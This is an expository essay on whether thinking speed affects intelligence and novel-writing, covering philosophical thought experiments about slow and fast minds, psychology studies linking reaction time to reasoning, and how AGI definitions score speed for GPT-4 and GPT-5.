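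*Fast Thinking* argues that if a real mind makes no observable difference, inside the head or outside it, then nobody could ever find out which other people have one. That is a serious difficulty for Searle, but it doesn't settle whether the man in the room understands Chinese. The question about novels does not depend on whether he does, because readers can judge a manuscript without deciding whether its author was conscious, and Searle's argument sets no limit on how good the manuscript could be.

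Others have drawn nearly the opposite lesson from the room's slowness. Paul and Patricia Churchland imagined someone who waves a magnet in a dark room, sees no light, and concludes that light cannot consist of electromagnetic waves. The magnet does produce waves, but they oscillate far too slowly for the eye to detect. The psychologist Steven Pinker argued, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that Searle had likewise slowed thought down until people no longer recognise it. The philosopher Tim Maudlin also disagreed with Dennett, holding that extreme slowness violates no necessary condition for thinking. But the magnet is a slightly awkward example for Pinker's side, because nobody can read by the light of a hand-waved magnet. A slow process can be of the right kind and still lack a useful power, as Dennett said of the slow twin.

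In *Mind and Baud Rate* (1989), the philosopher Peter Suber asked more directly whether a mind depends on how fast its parts exchange information. He imagined a knob that slows every signal in a brain. As someone turns it, the mind might stop suddenly, fade gradually, or carry on as before, only slower. As an extreme case, he replaced the signals with pennies that someone carries on foot between pails light years apart.

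Suber found examples of properties that depend on speed and properties that don't. A slow processor can run the same software as a fast one and do the same work. But a balloon shrinks when its air cools, because the molecules inside move more slowly. This happens only if the air outside keeps pushing as hard as before. If the molecules outside slowed equally, the balloon would stay roughly the same size, apart from the pull of the rubber. So Suber's best example of a property that depends on speed actually depends on relative speed, as Dennett's argument implies.

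Suber distinguished the external rate a creature needs to keep up with its surroundings from the internal rate a brain or machine might need to have a mind at all. Dennett's argument is about the external rate. If there is no minimum internal rate, the pennies and pails could be an intelligence, and Suber accepted that consequence. In a note added in 2000, he reasoned that if a mind cannot notice the gaps between its own steps, slowing it down would leave it "just as sharp, only slower".

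Most of Suber's essay consists of questions, which are still open for consciousness but easier to answer for what a mind produces. A digital program that receives the same inputs and takes the same steps gives the same result at any speed.

### A novelist a million times slower

Suber pointed out that someone who reads a book at one word a year will lose the story. This happens because the reader's brain still runs at its usual speed and forgets nearly everything between words. If the whole mind, including its forgetting, slowed down by the same factor as the reading, the reader might follow the story without trouble.

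A writer whose whole mind runs a million times slower needs a million years for a book that would otherwise take one year. But by the last chapter, the writer remembers the first as well as any other novelist would. If a slow writer and a fast writer start with the same knowledge and take the same steps, they produce the same manuscript.

The world outside does not slow down, however, so Dennett's point about relative speed still applies. A pedestrian has to beat the oncoming car, but a novelist only has to beat death. If a book takes *T* years at normal speed, a writer who is *k* times slower can finish it in a working life of *L* years only if

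$$k \times T \leq L$$

A writer who normally takes a year to write a book could run up to 50 times slower and still finish it within a 50-year working life. At a thousand times slower, the writer would complete only 18 days' worth of normal-speed work in those 50 years.

A machine may be able to run for much longer, but its readers will change in the meantime. People today can read Shakespeare after four centuries with the help of some notes, but they need a translation for *Beowulf*, which is at least a thousand years old. A book that takes a year at human speed would take a thousand years at a thousandth of that speed, and by then readers could not understand it unless the author had kept rewriting it in newer English. A satire on a particular government has to appear much sooner.

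A novelist must think fast enough to finish the book within their lifetime and before readers have changed too much to understand it. Dennett's argument gives no reason to expect a mind faster than that to write better prose.

The threshold is harder to meet while the author is still learning about people. Speech at 150 words a minute would seem like 1,500 to a child whose mind had always run ten times slower than normal, and a one-minute quarrel would seem to last six seconds. The child could study books at any pace and replay recordings slowly, but could hardly take part in a conversation, because other people would not wait. As an adult, this person might write worse fiction for lack of experience, even with unlimited time to write. This problem matters much less for a language model that learns from text people have already written.

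### A dog's mind at high speed

In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge imagined a dog's mind running faster than normal and asked, "Would a thousand years of doggy living add up to any human insight?" At a million times normal speed, those thousand years would take less than nine hours.

Vinge clearly expected that a dog's mind would not reach human insight by running faster. He called a human-level mind that runs fast "weak superhumanity" and thought "strong superhumanity" would take more than a higher clock speed. The dog was his only argument, but it is hard to see how he could be wrong about it, since a dog has no language to write in and would not acquire one by living as a dog for another thousand years.

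The sped-up dog is weaker evidence about a human novelist, who can already write and might improve with more time. Vinge also allowed that the result might be different if someone "cleverly rewired" the dog's mind before speeding it up. Such rewiring amounts to a better program, so on this point he is close to McCarthy. But Vinge thought it far-fetched that anyone would build a human-level mind on weak hardware by letting it run slowly. Like Moravec, he expected that finding the program would involve many false starts, and therefore take more computing power than running it.

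The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) contains the best-known account of a mind that is merely fast. Pablo's *Speed superintelligence*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, paraphrases Bostrom's idea of a speed superintelligence as a mind that matches an ordinary human mind in ability but works far more quickly.

*On the potential of superfast minds* (Milan, 2024) quotes Bostrom's example of a whole brain emulation, a detailed copy of a human brain running as software. Bostrom says that at 10,000 times human speed, it could read a book in a few seconds and write a PhD thesis in an afternoon. At a million times, it could do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day. The arithmetic is about right, since a four-hour afternoon at the lower speed equals 40,000 hours of human thought, and an eight-hour day at the higher speed equals about 900 years. A novel that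 takes a human 1,000 hours would take six minutes at the lower speed and under four seconds at the higher. Such speeds may be out of reach, because physics limits how fast any system can change state (Sandberg, 2018).

Bostrom also wrote that, at 10,000 times human speed, this mind would watch a friend's dropped teacup sink towards the carpet for "several hours". That is somewhat too long, because a fall from chest height takes about half a second, or less than an hour and a half at that speed. But the fast mind would still have the opposite problem from Dennett's slow twin and would spend much of its time waiting for things to happen.

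Bostrom described speed as one of three forms of superintelligence. The others are collective superintelligence, in which many minds work together, and quality superintelligence, which can carry out tasks that people cannot manage in practice. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the book, compares the three to baking a cake faster, baking more cakes and baking better ones. In a piece for the online magazine Edge, Bostrom wrote that machines' better designs and learning methods "may be even more important" than their advantages in processing power and memory.

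He also thought that each kind of superintelligence could eventually lead to the others. A very fast mind might spend its thousand years designing a better mind, which would then write a better novel. Speed would have helped a great deal in that case, but only by giving the fast mind time to design the better one.

### More study in the same year

A novelist who could finish a first draft in six minutes could spend the rest of the year reading, practicing and revising. Even at ten times normal speed, a novelist could do ten years of work in one calendar year, and the resulting book would probably be better than one written in a year at normal speed.

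An ordinary writer who spent ten years on the book could get the same benefit, since extra time and extra speed both increase the total work. On a single book, the fast writer has an advantage only if both must deliver on the same date, and novels seldom have a deadline that strict. But the ordinary writer's extra time has to fit within a lifetime. A novelist who worked for 50 years at ten times normal speed would have 500 years of practice, which no ordinary novelist can have. Speed above the threshold can therefore improve the prose if the writer keeps learning.

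Not every mind can keep learning from extra thinking time. If a language model's parameters stay fixed after training, running it faster lets it learn only what it can write down and read again. Even people may reach a limit. Vinge wrote in *Technological Singularity* (1993), another version of his essay, that a mind that stays at the same capacity would after a few thousand years look "more like a repeating tape loop than a person". At a million times normal speed, a mind would live through those years in a day or two. Any such limit is guesswork, because nobody has practised anything for a thousand years.

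Speed also has a limited effect on revision, because revision depends on the writer's judgement. An author who cannot see that a chapter is dull may keep it through a hundred drafts. Reading more widely might help the author see the problem, but rereading the same draft faster would not.

A fast writer also has to wait for other people. Suppose that a novel takes 25 weeks of the author's own work and that readers need four weeks in total to comment on the drafts. If the author's mind speeds up by a factor of *s* while the readers stay as they are, the time in weeks is

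$$\frac{25}{s} + 4$$

The book takes 29 weeks at normal speed and six and a half weeks at ten times normal speed. Increasing the speed to 10,000 times normal saves only another two and a half weeks, because nearly all the remaining time is spent waiting for readers. At that speed, each week of waiting would feel like 192 years to the author.

A novelist whose mind ran 10,000 times faster would have 10,000 years of thought for every year of events in the human world. The novelist could spend that time revising alone or exchanging drafts with other fast minds, but neither would show how ordinary readers respond to the book. The novelist would also have little new experience of other people to write about. A tenfold increase in speed might therefore be enough to give a novelist most of the benefit of extra practice.

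## Mental speed and reasoning ability in people

People differ a little in how quickly they think, and psychologists have been asking for over a century whether faster thinkers also reason better. On average they do, but the link is modest and its cause is still disputed.

### How psychologists measure mental speed

A test of mental speed has to be so easy that only the response time matters. In a test of *simple reaction time*, a person presses one key as soon as a signal appears. In a test of *choice reaction time*, any of several signals can appear, and the person presses the key assigned to that signal.

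The *Hick task* measures reaction time both with and without a choice. Borter, Schlegel and Troche (2023), in *How Speededness of a Reasoning Test and the Complexity of Mental Speed*, gave it to 200 people aged 17 to 30. Each participant saw one, two or four rectangles on a screen. After one to two seconds, a plus sign appeared in one of them, and the participant pressed the matching key. The sign's position carries no information with one rectangle, one bit with two and two bits with four. The average response took 263 milliseconds with one rectangle, 321 with two and 402 with four. Each bit added about 70 milliseconds on average, or roughly 14 bits a second. That is close to Zheng and Meister's estimate of 10 bits a second for human behaviour in general.

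*Inspection time* is a measure of mental speed that doesn't depend on how fast a person can move their fingers. An image flashes briefly, and the person can take as long as they like to report what it was. The score is the shortest exposure at which they answer correctly. *The Contribution of Oculomotor Functions to Rates of Visual Information Processing* found that older adults need a longer exposure than younger ones to detect a familiar image.

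Reaction time depends on more than mental speed. People may respond slowly because of slow vision, slow finger movements or wandering attention, and some slow down on purpose. *Traumatic Brain Injury-Induced White Matter Disruption and Its Impact on Information Processing*, a 2026 review, warns that patients with head injuries may answer slowly because they are trying to avoid mistakes.

### The correlation with reasoning

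Borter and colleagues also gave their participants a reasoning test made up of four sets of visual puzzles, such as finding the next figure in a series or the odd one out. Each set had a time limit of three or four minutes. Reasoning ability correlated with reaction time at −.42, meaning that people with shorter reaction times tended to score higher.

Squaring the correlation of −.42 shows that 18 per cent of the variation in one measure goes along with variation in the other. IQ scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, so someone who guessed that everybody had the average IQ would typically be off by 15 points, and someone who took mental speed into account would be off by 13.6. In practice the improvement would be smaller, because −.42 is an estimate of the correlation between the underlying traits, with measurement error removed, and measured reaction times predict actual test scores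 less well.

Some of the correlation could also come from the time limit, since quicker people get to more of the questions. Borter and colleagues tried to remove this effect by assuming that running out of time doesn't affect the early questions in each set but increasingly affects the later ones, then estimating reasoning ability with that pattern taken out. The correlation fell to −.32, or 10 per cent of the variation. They acknowledged that the correction is imperfect, because people also get tired and learn the rules as they go along.

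Studies that compared timed tests with untimed ones give mixed results. In one that Borter and colleagues describe, half the participants took timed intelligence tests and half took untimed ones. The correlation between mental speed and test scores was slightly stronger without the time limit, but the difference wasn't significant. In another study, with 367 participants, the correlation was weaker without the limit but still present. Time limits probably inflate the correlation in some tests, but they don't cause it.

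Borter and colleagues then split the reaction times themselves. They treated a person's time with *n* rectangles as

$$RT(n) = B + n \times C$$

where *B* is the part that stays the same however many rectangles there are, and *C* is the part that grows with the number of choices. With the time limit accounted for, reasoning hardly correlated with *B* at all (−.07), but it correlated with *C* at −.48. The tendency to run out of time showed the reverse pattern, with −.29 for *B* and −.02 for *C*.

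So basic quickness seems to have helped people finish the test, while the people slowed least by extra choices solved the puzzles best. *C* may not be speed in the ordinary sense, though. With four rectangles, a participant has to remember four pairings of positions and keys, so *C* may partly measure working memory. Borter and colleagues favour an explanation of this kind. The figure of −.07 is also imprecise. Its p-value of .59 implies a standard error of about .13, so the true correlation could plausibly lie anywhere between about −.3 and +.2.

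Pooled results are a better guide to the size of the link. *Mene Mene Tekel Upharsin* (Schmitz and Wilhelm, 2019) reports a meta-analysis, which combines many studies, in which correlations between simple speed tasks and intelligence ranged from −.22 to −.45. For the Hick task, another meta-analysis found correlations of −.18 with no choice to make and −.28 with four alternatives, which correspond to 3 and 8 per cent of the variation in intelligence.

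All of these correlations come from a narrow range of speeds. With four rectangles, the fastest person in the 2023 sample averaged 224 milliseconds and the slowest 600, less than a threefold difference (Borter and colleagues had capped three extreme averages at 600). If slowness only lengthened the writing time, a novel that took the fastest participant 1,000 hours would take the slowest about 2,700. The correlations don't show what a thousandfold change in speed would do, because no two people differ by nearly that much.

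### How speed could cause ability

The psychologist Timothy Salthouse proposed the most influential account of how mental speed could affect reasoning, to explain why people get worse at memory and reasoning tasks as they age. *A watershed model of individual differences in fluid intelligence* (Kievit, Davis and colleagues, 2016) and *Time for a Systems Biological Approach to Cognitive Aging?* both describe his two mechanisms.

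In the *limited-time mechanism*, slow early steps use up the time that later steps need. Suppose a problem takes ten steps and the test allows 30 seconds. Someone who takes three seconds a step finishes just in time, but someone who takes four completes only seven steps.

In the *simultaneity mechanism*, the result of an early step fades from working memory before the person can use it. If a result lasts *D* seconds and each step takes *s* seconds, the person can still use it for the next

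$$\frac{D}{s}$$

steps. With *D* at 12 seconds, the faster person can combine a result with something they work out four steps later, and the slower person can manage only three. If the problem calls for a gap of four, the slower person fails even with no time limit.

The limited-time mechanism can hardly matter for a novel, unless the author is so slow that a lifetime is too short. The simultaneity mechanism could matter a good deal. Suber's slow reader could follow the story because forgetting slowed down by the same factor as reading. In real people, thinking may slow down while forgetting carries on at its usual rate, and then slowness costs more than time. (Writing the result on paper gets round the problem.)

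Kievit and colleagues review several studies that followed people over time and fit Salthouse's account. One tested 185 children aged 8 to 13 twice. In the best-fitting model, gains in speed improved working memory, which improved reasoning. A study of older adults found that a decline in speed predicted later decline in reasoning and other abilities.

Kievit and colleagues also tested 555 adults aged 18 to 87 and scanned their *white matter*, the bundles of fibres that connect different parts of the brain. A model in which white matter affects speed and speed affects reasoning fitted the data better than competing models. But they measured each person only once, so the fit cannot establish what causes what. Even in studies that follow people over time, speed might decline first only because the same underlying damage affects it before it affects reasoning.

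In *Disentangling the Effects of Processing Speed on the Association between Age Differences*, Schubert, Hagemann and colleagues (2019) found that age differences did not account for the link between speed and reasoning. Age was an obvious possible explanation in a sample like this, since older people are slower and worse at abstract puzzles.

Speed might also help people learn. *Processing speed moderates the relationship between age and crystallized intelligence* (2026) argues that people who process information faster pick up vocabulary and concepts more efficiently, which would be useful to a novelist. A slow learner can make up for this by reading for longer, within the limits of a lifetime. The same paper describes the exact contributions of speed, memory and knowledge as uncertain.

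### A shared cause

Perhaps mental speed and reasoning ability are correlated because both depend on some other property of the brain. If so, increasing speed alone would not improve reasoning.

Mortality data give this idea some indirect support. In *Learning how network structure shapes decision-making for bio-inspired computing*, Schirner, Deco and Ritter (2023) review evidence that reaction time is a better predictor of when people will die than any known risk factor except smoking, including high blood pressure and obesity. Reaction time also accounts for two thirds of the link between intelligence and mortality. Responding slowly on a test does not itself cause death, so reaction time must partly reflect the general condition of a person's brain and body. That condition could easily affect reasoning too.

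Schirner and colleagues also point out that people who train their mental speed do not get better at tasks they haven't practised. If speed caused ability, one might expect them to improve at those tasks too. But training may make people quicker only at the practised task and not at thinking in general, in which case training studies have not tested Salthouse's theory.

The shared cause could also be psychological. Mashburn and colleagues (2023) describe mental speed and *executive attention*, the ability to stay focused and avoid distraction, as rival explanations of differences in intelligence. One finding, the *worst performance rule*, seems to favour attention. When researchers sort each person's responses by speed, the slowest ones often predict intelligence best. Intelligent people's quickest responses may be unremarkable, but they have fewer very slow ones, perhaps because their attention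 lapses less often.

Schmitz, Rotter and Wilhelm (2018), in *Scoring Alternatives for Mental Speed Tests*, are rightly more cautious about this. Some studies have found that fast and slow responses predict intelligence equally well. Speed alone could also be the explanation, because anyone who takes in evidence slowly will have some very slow responses by chance, even if their attention never lapses.

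### Raising mental speed with nicotine

One way to separate these explanations is to make people faster and see whether they reason better. Schubert, Hagemann and colleagues (2018) did this in *Faster, but not smarter*, using nicotine absorbed through the skin. Each of the 47 participants took the tests once with nicotine and once with a placebo, and neither they nor the people testing them knew which was which.

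Schubert and colleagues measured speed with the *Sternberg task*, in which a person memorises a short list and then decides whether a given item was on it. Nicotine shortened reaction times. It also made the P3 appear earlier; this is a wave of electrical activity in the brain that occurs a few tenths of a second after a stimulus. Scores on the intelligence tests did not change significantly. The researchers concluded that their results contradict theories in which greater speed causes greater intelligence, and suggested that structural properties of the brain affect both speed and intelligence.

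The numbers in their conference abstract, *Faster equals smarter?*, are less decisive than that. The p-value was .026 for reaction time and .078 for intelligence scores (F(1,43) = 3.25). The second value means that a difference in intelligence scores at least that large would turn up about eight times in a hundred even if nicotine had no effect. The estimated effect sizes (ω²) were similar, .08 for reaction time and .05 for intelligence, which is weak grounds for saying that nicotine affected one and not the other.

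An F value doesn't show whether scores rose or fell. If they rose, and if the same person's IQ scores on two occasions correlate at .8, the result corresponds to a gain of roughly 2.5 IQ points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.3 to 5.3. Under these assumptions, the study can rule out a gain of six points or more.

The theory never predicted a gain that large. If reaction times are equally repeatable, nicotine speeded people up by about 0.21 standard deviations, where one standard deviation is the typical difference between a person and the average. Suppose that the whole correlation of .42 from the 2023 study is causal. The expected gain is then

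$$0.42 \times 0.21 \times 15 \approx 1.3 \text{ IQ points}$$

An experiment with 47 people would usually miss an effect this small. Detecting it 80% of the time would take about 400 people. But if the scores actually fell, the confidence interval would run from −5.3 to 0.3, and the experiment would be evidence against the theory.

An earlier experiment had the opposite result. Stough and colleagues (1994) reported in *Smoking and Raven IQ* that people scored significantly higher on Raven's Advanced Progressive Matrices, a reasoning test, in a session with smoking than in one without. Each question asks the person to choose the missing piece of a grid of patterns. Stough, Mangan and colleagues (1995), in *Effects of nicotine on perceptual speed*, then found that smoking a cigarette shortened inspection time compared with both sham smoking and not smoking.

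These two results are consistent with nicotine improving reasoning by increasing processing speed, but they have other possible explanations. People can usually tell whether they have just smoked, and those who expect to do better may try harder. Regular smokers may also do badly without a cigarette, so the smoking session might only have restored their normal performance. Nicotine also makes people more alert, which could improve reasoning independently of speed. The double-blind experiment is better designed, but it doesn't rule out the effect of alertness either. Speed may therefore have a small causal effect on reasoning, but the nicotine studies give little support to a large one.

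### Faster on easy problems, slower on hard ones

Schirner and colleagues found an exception to the rule that intelligent people are quicker. They analysed 1,176 young adults who had taken two simple speed tests and a reasoning test of 24 pattern puzzles of increasing difficulty, with no time limit. People with higher general intelligence did better on the speed tests, with correlations of .25 and .43, but took longer over their correct answers on the reasoning test.

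Better reasoners may take longer on the test simply because they see harder questions. The test stops after five wrong answers in a row, so they get further, and the harder questions they reach take everyone longer. Schirner and colleagues therefore compared response times one question at a time. People with higher scores reached the right answer faster than others on the first eight questions but more slowly on the remaining sixteen.

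Guessing may also distort the results, and its effect is harder to remove. Schirner and colleagues timed only correct answers, and when weak reasoners get a very hard question right, it is often by guessing. Guesses are quick, so some of the difference in response times on the hardest questions could come from low scorers guessing rather than high scorers thinking slowly.

A standard model of decisions, the *diffusion model*, shows how a person who processes information faster can still answer more slowly. In this model, evidence builds up noisily until it reaches one of two thresholds, and the person then gives the corresponding answer. The *drift rate*, *v*, is how fast evidence for the right answer builds up. The distance between the thresholds, *a*, is how cautious the person is. If the process starts midway between the thresholds and the noise has a fixed size of one unit, then

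$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-va}} \qquad \text{mean decision time} = \frac{a}{2v}\tanh\left(\frac{va}{2}\right)$$

Suppose that one person always gathers evidence twice as fast as another, and also becomes twice as cautious when a problem is hard. With some made-up values, the model gives these results:

| Problem | Person | Drift rate | Caution | Correct | Time (arbitrary units) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
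| Easy | Stronger reasoner | 2 | 2 | 98% | 0.5 |
| Easy | Weaker reasoner | 1 | 2 | 88% | 0.8 |
| Hard | Stronger reasoner | 0.5 | 4 | 88% | 3.0 |
| Hard | Weaker reasoner | 0.25 | 2 | 62% | 1.0 |

The stronger reasoner gathers evidence faster but takes three times as long on the hard problem. A pattern puzzle involves many decisions rather than one, so the table is only an illustration, but it shows that a person can think quickly and still take longer to answer.

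Schirner and colleagues offer a more biological explanation. They built a computer model of the brain, with 379 connected regions, for each of 650 participants. They then adjusted the balance of excitation and inhibition in each model's connections until activity in its regions rose and fell together in the same pattern as in the person's brain scans. To each model they attached a small decision circuit with two groups of simulated neurons, one for each option. Evidence for an option excites its group, which suppresses the other, and the group that becomes dominant determines the choice. When input from the rest of the brain is weak, the circuit takes longer to decide, so it takes in more evidence and makes fewer mistakes. Its working memory also becomes harder to overwrite. The models of people with higher reasoning scores made slower and more accurate decisions.

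The link between the models and the people is weak. For individuals, response time on the reasoning test correlated at only −.11 with the strength of the simulated currents and .13 with their synchrony, so each accounts for less than 2 per cent of the variation. The correlations were much higher, around .7, when the researchers averaged people into groups, because averaging removes most of the differences that the model fails to explain. Schirner and colleagues acknowledge that their mechanism may be one of infinitely many that would fit the data.

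The explanation also seems to miss the most interesting part of the finding, which is that the better reasoners were fast on the easy questions and slow only on the hard ones. Synchrony between brain regions may help explain why some people are slower than others, but people with more of it took longer over every question, easy or hard, and it had almost no correlation with general intelligence (.02).

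Varying the time limit can test whether the slowness is useful. In *Should Intelligence Tests Be Speeded or Unspeeded?*, Gonthier (2023) randomly assigned 295 students to do 18 of Raven's matrices with no time limit, with 20 minutes or with 10. Students with no limit took 12 minutes on average, and almost all of them finished within 20. Yet the students given 20 minutes hurried from the first question and finished in about ten. They scored 0.35 standard deviations lower than the students with no limit, and those given 10 minutes scored 0.59 lower.

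Running out of time cannot explain this, because students failed to reach only 0.2 per cent of the questions when they had 20 minutes and 2 per cent when they had 10. Hurrying does not explain all of it either, because students under time pressure were less accurate even when Gonthier compared answers that had taken the same time. They were also less confident and seem to have guessed more. A deadline therefore changes how people think as well as cutting their thinking short, and a slow machine working without a deadline would avoid both effects.

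Gonthier also found that stronger reasoners and people who enjoy difficult thinking spent longer on the hard questions when they had no time limit. A 10-minute limit mostly removed both differences, but it lowered everyone's accuracy by about the same amount. It should have hurt the stronger reasoners more if their advantage came mainly from the extra time. Gonthier suggests that very long efforts on the hardest questions bring diminishing returns. Stronger reasoners may work longer because they can see that a problem is worth more work, and most of their advantage may come from something else.

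### Speed and creative thinking

Most psychological research on creativity uses tests of *divergent thinking*, in which people produce many ideas, such as unusual uses for a brick. Gerwig, Miroshnik and colleagues (2021), in *The Relationship between Intelligence and Divergent Thinking*, combined 112 studies with 34,610 participants and found a correlation of .25 between intelligence and divergent thinking. Intelligence therefore accounts statistically for about 6 per cent of the variation in divergent thinking, which is only one ingredient of creativity.

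Mental speed plays some part in tests of divergent thinking, but its role depends largely on the time limit and the scoring. *Investigating age-related differences in semantic control mechanisms involved in creative cognition*, a 2025 study, names both processing speed and reasoning ability as established predictors of divergent thinking. Gerwig and colleagues describe a study in which intelligence and divergent thinking correlated more strongly when people had about two minutes for each task than when they had about eight. Mental speed accounted for the stronger link, as one would expect if the score is the number of ideas, because a quick person lists more of them in two minutes.

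More recent research suggests that this effect of timing should not appear when people are told to be creative and judges rate the quality of their ideas. Gerwig and colleagues also note that slow typists may think of more ideas than they can type in the time allowed. Some of the apparent advantage of quick thinkers could therefore come from faster typing.

A novelist has almost no deadline, so is much closer to the eight-minute condition than to the two-minute one. These tests also involve listing separate ideas, whereas a novelist has to make ideas fit together over hundreds of pages. The tests therefore leave out much of the work in which the simultaneity mechanism might make speed important.

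Creative people may show the same pattern as the strong reasoners. *Short-Term Attentional Perseveration Associated with Real-Life Creative Achievement* describes work by Vartanian and colleagues in which people who did well on tests of creative potential were faster than others on simple tasks but slower on tasks with distracting or ambiguous information. It suggests that such people adjust their attention to the task, "speeding up when they can and slowing down when they must". If so, controlling their pace would help writers more than a high top speed, though none of the participants in this research had to write anything as long as a short story.

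## Whether definitions of human-level AI should count speed

Researchers usually call human-level AI *artificial general intelligence*, or AGI, and their definitions differ on whether it has to be fast. Mark Gubrud, who first used the term in 1997, used it for systems that rival or surpass the human brain "in complexity and speed". *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) quotes him but leaves speed out of its own list of the abilities that make up general intelligence.

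### Ten speed tasks

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed definition that scores speed. It defines AGI as an AI that at least equals a well-educated adult in the range and level of its mental abilities. It scores this using the *Cattell-Horn-Carroll model*, which most major intelligence tests now follow. Psychologists built the model with factor analysis, a statistical method that groups tests on which the same people tend to do well. The model has general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning in the middle, and more than 80 narrow abilities at the bottom. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) lists one version with 16 broad abilities, three of which are kinds of speed: in simple mental tasks, in reactions and decisions, and in movement.

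Factor analysis can only find abilities in which people differ. If everyone reacted equally quickly, it would find no speed ability, although people would still need to react in time to avoid cars. The model is therefore good evidence that people vary in speed, but it doesn't show that a mind needs human speed to think at a human level.

Hendrycks and colleagues score ten abilities, each worth 10 points: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, reasoning, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing and speed. A total of 100 per cent counts as AGI. OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27 per cent and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57. On speed, both got 3 points out of 10, for the same three tasks:

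| Speed task | Example | Points (each model) |
|---|---|---|
| Perceptual search | Find every "a" and "t" in a passage | 0 |
| Perceptual comparison | Spot the names that differ between two lists | 0 |
| Reading speed | Read for 60 seconds, then answer a question | 1 |
| Writing speed | Copy as much of a passage as possible in 60 seconds | 1 |
| Number facility | Work out 9 × 10 × 11 | 1 |
| Simple reaction time | Say "hello" immediately | 0 |
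| Choice reaction time | Answer L or R to match an arrow | 0 |
| Inspection time | Find the one character that differs between two strings | 0 |
| Comparison speed | Choose the larger of 5.11 and 5.9 | 0 |
| Pointer fluency | Draw as many circles as possible with a mouse in 30 seconds | 0 |

A system earns the point for a task if it is at least as fast as the average well-educated adult, counting any time it spends "thinking" first. Hendrycks and colleagues explain the zeros by noting that several tasks involve images or sound, which GPT-4 could not handle and GPT-5 handled slowly. GPT-4 therefore lost points for speed partly because it couldn't see or hear, which a faster chip would not have fixed, and it had already lost all 20 points for vision and hearing. Some of the other examples are plain text, but Hendrycks and colleagues give no response times, so it is hard to tell how narrowly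 the models failed.

Speed also affects the score outside its own category. Six of the points for memory retrieval are for fluency, which usually means producing as many good answers as possible in 60 seconds. Another point depends on holding a conversation without long delays, and one more on scanning a picture quickly and accurately. Including the speed category itself, up to 18 of the 100 points depend at least partly on speed.

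### What happens to the scores without speed

Dropping the speed category leaves 90 points. GPT-5 then has 54 of them and GPT-4 has 24:

$$\frac{57-3}{90} = 60\% \qquad \frac{27-3}{90} \approx 27\%$$

GPT-5 gains three percentage points because speed was one of its weaker abilities. GPT-4's score hardly changes, because its 3 out of 10 for speed was about its average.

In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) argues against weighting the ten abilities equally. He compares a system that is fast but cannot store new memories with one that is slow but can. Under equal weights, these count as equally serious failures, but "a slow system can still learn and reason over time", while one that cannot store new memories cannot build on its experience. He adds that speed is less closely tied to general intelligence in people than reasoning is. He suggests weights of 6 per cent for speed and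 14 per cent for reasoning, which he describes as illustrative.

| Treatment of speed | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| One of ten equal abilities | 27% | 57% |
| Dropped | 27% | 60% |
| Full marks assumed | 34% | 64% |
| Reynolds's weights for all ten abilities | 30% | 64% |

Most of the rise in the last row comes from changes to the other weights. Cutting speed's weight to 6 per cent and scaling the rest up equally would raise GPT-5's score to only 58 per cent.

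The weight given to speed matters even less for deciding whether a system is an AGI. A system must score 100 per cent to qualify, so failing the speed tasks rules it out whether they are worth ten points or one. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a comparison of AGI definitions, also treats this definition as requiring parity across the full range of abilities. By this standard, a machine that ran a thousand times slower than a well-educated adult but matched one in everything else would not be an AGI.

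These scores are out of date as a measure of AI progress. In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' website for the definition still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and nobody appears to have published a full set of scores for a 2026 model.

### A stricter average

An ordinary average lets a system make up for a weak ability with strong ones. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes an average that allows less of this. If $s_i$ is the score on the $i$-th of ten abilities, then

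$$M_p = \left(\frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} s_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

The exponent *p* sets how far strong abilities can make up for weak ones. At *p* = 1, $M_p$ is the ordinary average. As *p* falls, low scores pull the result down further. At *p* = 0, where the formula is undefined, Fourati uses the geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the product of the ten scores. The final score is the average of $M_p$ over all values of *p* from −1 to 1.

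Suppose a system scores 100 per cent on nine abilities and 30 per cent on speed. The ordinary average is 93 per cent and Fourati's is 88, a mild penalty. If the system scores zero on speed, the ordinary average is still 90 per cent, but Fourati's drops to about 38, a harsh penalty for a system whose only weakness is speed.

On Fourati's measure, GPT-4 falls from 27 to 7 per cent and GPT-5 from 58 (the current total is 57) to 24. Speed has little to do with this. Full marks for speed would raise GPT-5's score on his formula only from 24 to 27 per cent. Its score is low mainly because it gets zero for storing long-term memories. Fourati reported a substantial improvement when he raised that zero to 30 per cent, which works out at a total of about 55 per cent.

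The measure also depends on how zeros are handled. A single zero would make the geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces each zero with a millionth of full marks. This gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16 per cent, but a replacement a hundred times smaller would give 10 per cent. He also applies the geometric mean within each ability, which reduces the speed score from 30 per cent to almost zero because GPT-5 scored zero on seven of the ten speed tasks.

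Fourati argues that 24 per cent is more realistic than 58 because GPT-5 Pro, a stronger version of the model, scored about 18 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles. This is weak support because a puzzle test score depends on how hard the designers made the puzzles.

### Full marks for writing

GPT-5 scored 10 out of 10 for reading and writing, but only three of those points are for composing text. Another three are for reading comprehension, three for grammar and proofreading, and one for recognising letters and words. The score is therefore limited evidence that GPT-5 writes as well as a well-educated adult at any length.

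The example writing tasks are a sentence containing "ocean", "moon" and "tide", a paragraph on the benefits of exercise, and an essay on remote work. A system earns all three points if it scores at least 4 out of 6 on essay questions from the GRE, an admissions test for American graduate schools. Candidates have 30 minutes to write a GRE essay, which needs an argument and clear sentences but no characters or plot. A 90,000-word novel is 150 times as long as a 600-word essay, which is long for the GRE.

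GPT-4 had already scored 3 out of 3 for writing in 2023, so this score cannot show whether GPT-5 writes better. The closest thing to a creative writing exercise is a fluency task in which a system has to describe a sunset in three different moods.

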